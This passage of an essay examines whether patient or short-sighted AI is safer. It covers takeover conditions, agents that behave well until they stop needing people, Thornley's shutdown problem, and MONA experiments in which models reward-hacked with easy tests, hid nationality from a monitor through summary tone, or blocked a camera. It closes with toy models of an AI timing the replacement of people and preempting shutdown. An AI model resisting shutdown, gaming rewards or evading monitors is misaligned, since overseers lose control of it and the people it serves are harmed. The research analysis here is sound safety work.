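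By Restrepo's figures, AI could still depend on people for some time. He estimates that the world's computers can do about 10²¹ calculations a second, and one human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all those computers. The comparison is very rough, because a computer may need far more or far less capacity than a brain to do the same job, and an AI wouldn't need to replace everyone to stop depending on people.

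Several models from 2026 describe how AI might replace people. In a simulated economy in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), basic human-level AI cuts specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' wages from 2.41 to 1.30, but employment doesn't fall. So people can remain useful while keeping much less of what they produce. Even alongside superintelligence, they can keep working if their wages are low enough to compete with the cost of computing but high enough to make work worthwhile. As computing gets cheaper, there may no longer be a wage that meets both conditions.

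People can also lose a task they are better at. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) considers work done in successive steps, where someone has to check the AI's output. Suppose a person takes 10 minutes to write a summary, while having an AI write it and checking the result takes 15. If the summary were the only step, the person would write it. But if the AI already does the steps before and after it, a single check at the end may cover all three, and letting the AI write the summary might add only 2 minutes. The paper proves that, with suitable neighbouring steps, a person can lose a task this way however large their advantage at it is.

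Some protections for human jobs today depend on people being in charge. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a company replaces a person when an AI costs less after allowing for its errors and for the legal and reputational risks of using it. A machine that no government could punish would still have to account for errors, but it could ignore those risks, so it might replace people sooner than a company would.

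These results are theoretical, so we can't use them to predict how quickly a real AI could do without people. But they give reasons to doubt that comparative advantage would make human work worth keeping forever.

Thompson briefly considers a machine that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. But such a machine may not want anything people could offer. If it did, it could take it, unless what it wanted was work that people could refuse to do.

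### The case for a short horizon

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists conditions an AI would have to meet to rationally try to take over the world. It would need to be able to plan, to care about what happens in the world, and to expect a better result from attempting a takeover than from behaving well, even after accounting for the risk of failure. It would also need a long enough time horizon to carry out the takeover and then use the power it had gained. For example, an AI that cares only about delivering coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes a year.

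How long a planning horizon must be to make an AI dangerous depends on the AI's abilities. A one-month horizon might be harmless in an AI that would need ten years to take over, but not in one that would need a week. Any fixed limit on the horizon therefore gives less protection as AI becomes more capable.

Carlsmith thinks earlier arguments about AI risk are weak on this point because they often assume that an AI would care about the whole future of the universe. Companies want AI that can, say, make money over the next year. Training an AI for such work gives us reason to expect a horizon of about that length, but not an unlimited one.

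Cohen and colleagues are especially concerned about AI systems trained to maximise a reward that people control. If people might withhold the reward, an agent that plans far enough ahead has a strong incentive to remove their control over it. The researchers also doubt that tests would reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent, partly because a patient agent that still needs people could gain by behaving well until it no longer needed them. Years of good treatment would therefore be little evidence of how it would treat people afterwards.

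Cohen and colleagues therefore propose banning long-term planning agents above some level of capability, strictly controlling the resources needed to build them, and making reporting mandatory. A year later, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* that leading AI systems were rapidly getting better at long-term planning.

A regulator might struggle to tell how far ahead an AI plans. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out on their own. Those sequences should be easier to observe than a planning horizon, although an agent that asks for approval at every step could still be following a long-term plan.

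### Patience and the off switch

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that patience can give an agent a reason to interfere with its own shutdown. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he says the aim is to build an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause that, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

One of his examples is an agent whose goal is to discover facts. Suppose people will switch it off tonight unless it spends today stopping them. If it works normally, it discovers 50 facts today and none tomorrow. If it spends today preventing the shutdown, it discovers none today but 101 tomorrow. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values tomorrow's 101 facts as much as about 91 facts today, so it prevents the shutdown. An agent with a discount factor of 0.3 values them as much as about 30 facts today, so it works normally and lets people switch it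 off.

We can't solve the problem just by making the agent very impatient, because it would also neglect any work that takes time to produce results. For example, an agent that prefers learning 50 facts today to learning 101 tomorrow wouldn't be much use as a researcher.

Thornley's theorem covers many goals besides discovering facts. It assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent and complete, meaning that for any two futures it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The theorem implies that if the agent would make a sacrifice now for a larger gain later, it would also make a sacrifice of the same size to prevent a later shutdown, or to cause one if it would rather be off. A more patient agent would make a larger sacrifice.

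An agent that refuses to be switched off won't necessarily cause a catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the claim that shutdown will be catastrophically difficult is supported by another of Thornley's theorems, which covers agents that can influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. An agent that would give up a day's work to stay on may not be able to stop people from switching it off, and it may have other goals that keep it from hurting them.

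Thornley's solution is to make the agent's preferences incomplete. He would train it to prefer better results among futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but to have no preference between futures in which it runs for different lengths of time. Such an agent might maintain a power station carefully for twenty years, because that is best if it runs for twenty years, without giving up anything to make sure it runs that long. If the training worked, the agent could care about upkeep as a patient owner would, without the usual interest in defending its position.

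### Training an agent one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to make an agent short-sighted without making it useless. Normally, training reinforces an action partly for the rewards it leads to later. Under MONA, training reinforces each action only for its immediate reward plus a score from an overseer, who judges how useful the action is likely to be later. The agent's discount factor is effectively 0, so the foresight comes from the overseer's score.

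MONA is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Under ordinary training, an agent can learn to take an innocent-looking step now because it makes cheating possible later. Under MONA, the agent gets no credit for the later reward, so training gives it no incentive to prepare the cheat.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed its own tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but far too easy, so it earned high rewards for programs that did badly on a separate set of proper tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward during training but wrote better programs.

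In another, the model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the information in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor rarely detected this. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

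A third experiment varied the horizon directly. A simple simulated agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw the box go in. The agent could get more reward by using one box to block the camera and then pushing both into the hole. Agents with longer training horizons were more likely to learn this trick. But when the overseer's scores were very inaccurate, agents with the shortest horizons failed at the task, while those with a moderately long horizon did well without cheating.

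The overseer also had to judge plans without seeing how they turned out. When Farquhar and colleagues instead scored each summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, the agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step cheating, such as writing a program that looks up the answers to its tests, and an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

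The main drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first took it for a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably have scored it badly. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the AI systems of the time because those systems could do only limited harm. That advice may need revisiting as AI becomes more capable.

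Like the plantation overseer, an agent trained this way doesn't bear the later losses. But while the overseer was paid according to this year's crop, the agent's reward would depend on somebody's judgement of the long-term effects of each day's work. People would do well under such an agent only if whoever scored it cared about them and could foresee the harm.

### How long the machine needs people

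Thompson and the safety researchers have less reason to disagree while people can still punish or switch off an AI. In his model, a machine that expects punishment buys the zinc whether it is patient or not. Patience could therefore add little to people's safety at this stage, but a patient machine would gain more from escaping their control. MONA works only at this stage, because it needs people who can withhold approval.

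The real disagreement is about what would happen if people lost control of AI. In that case, Thompson's argument favours a patient AI, at least while it needs people's work. A short-sighted AI that somehow gained power would be the worst kind to live under. But a patient AI also has more reason to invest in ending its dependence on people.

Suppose the people who run an AI's power stations and chip factories cost it 10 coins a year, counting what they keep and the resources they use. Robots could do the same work for 6 coins a year. They would cost 400 coins to build today, but that price falls by a fifth each year. Keeping people on costs the AI 4 coins a year more than running robots, so it does best to wait until another year's delay would save it less than 4 coins on building them.

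| Discount factor | Years until the AI replaces people |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 14 |

A more patient AI replaces people sooner, but the falling price of the robots matters more. If the price stayed at 60 coins, patience would determine whether the AI ever built them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the AI would value the savings at only 36 coins, so it would never build the robots. With a discount factor of 0.95, it would value them at 76 coins and build the robots at once.

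An AI could start treating people worse well before robots replaced them. Once it could predict when it would stop needing people, it would have reason to drive them hard in the years before then, just as even a very patient owner had reason to drive servants hard near the end of a fixed term.

Whether anyone could predict the date of replacement depends on what delays it. Restrepo describes one scenario in which computers could already do the work, but computing power is scarce, so they take over gradually. In another, computing power is plentiful, but nobody knows how to automate a task until a sudden breakthrough. People might then be well treated until the breakthrough and lose their protection almost immediately afterward.

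People who saw replacement coming would have reason to act while they still could, by refusing to build the robots or switching the AI off. A patient AI would have reason to prevent this, even if it had treated them well until then. As in Powell's model of war, neither side could easily convince the other that it would not use its strength later. The period just before the AI becomes self-sufficient could therefore be more dangerous than the years when both sides expect to need each other.

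Whether patience is safer depends on how it affects both the chance that people lose control of the AI and the harm that would follow. Suppose people would lose 100 coins under a short-sighted AI that took control, but only 40 under a patient one that taxed them. Patience is then safer only if the patient AI is less than 2.5 times as likely to take control. If the patient AI would later replace people and take the land they live on, the loss might rise from 40 to 90, and patience would be safer only if that AI were less than about 1.1 times as likely to take control. Nobody has reliable estimates of these chances or losses. The case for making an AI patient is weaker the faster it could learn to do without people.
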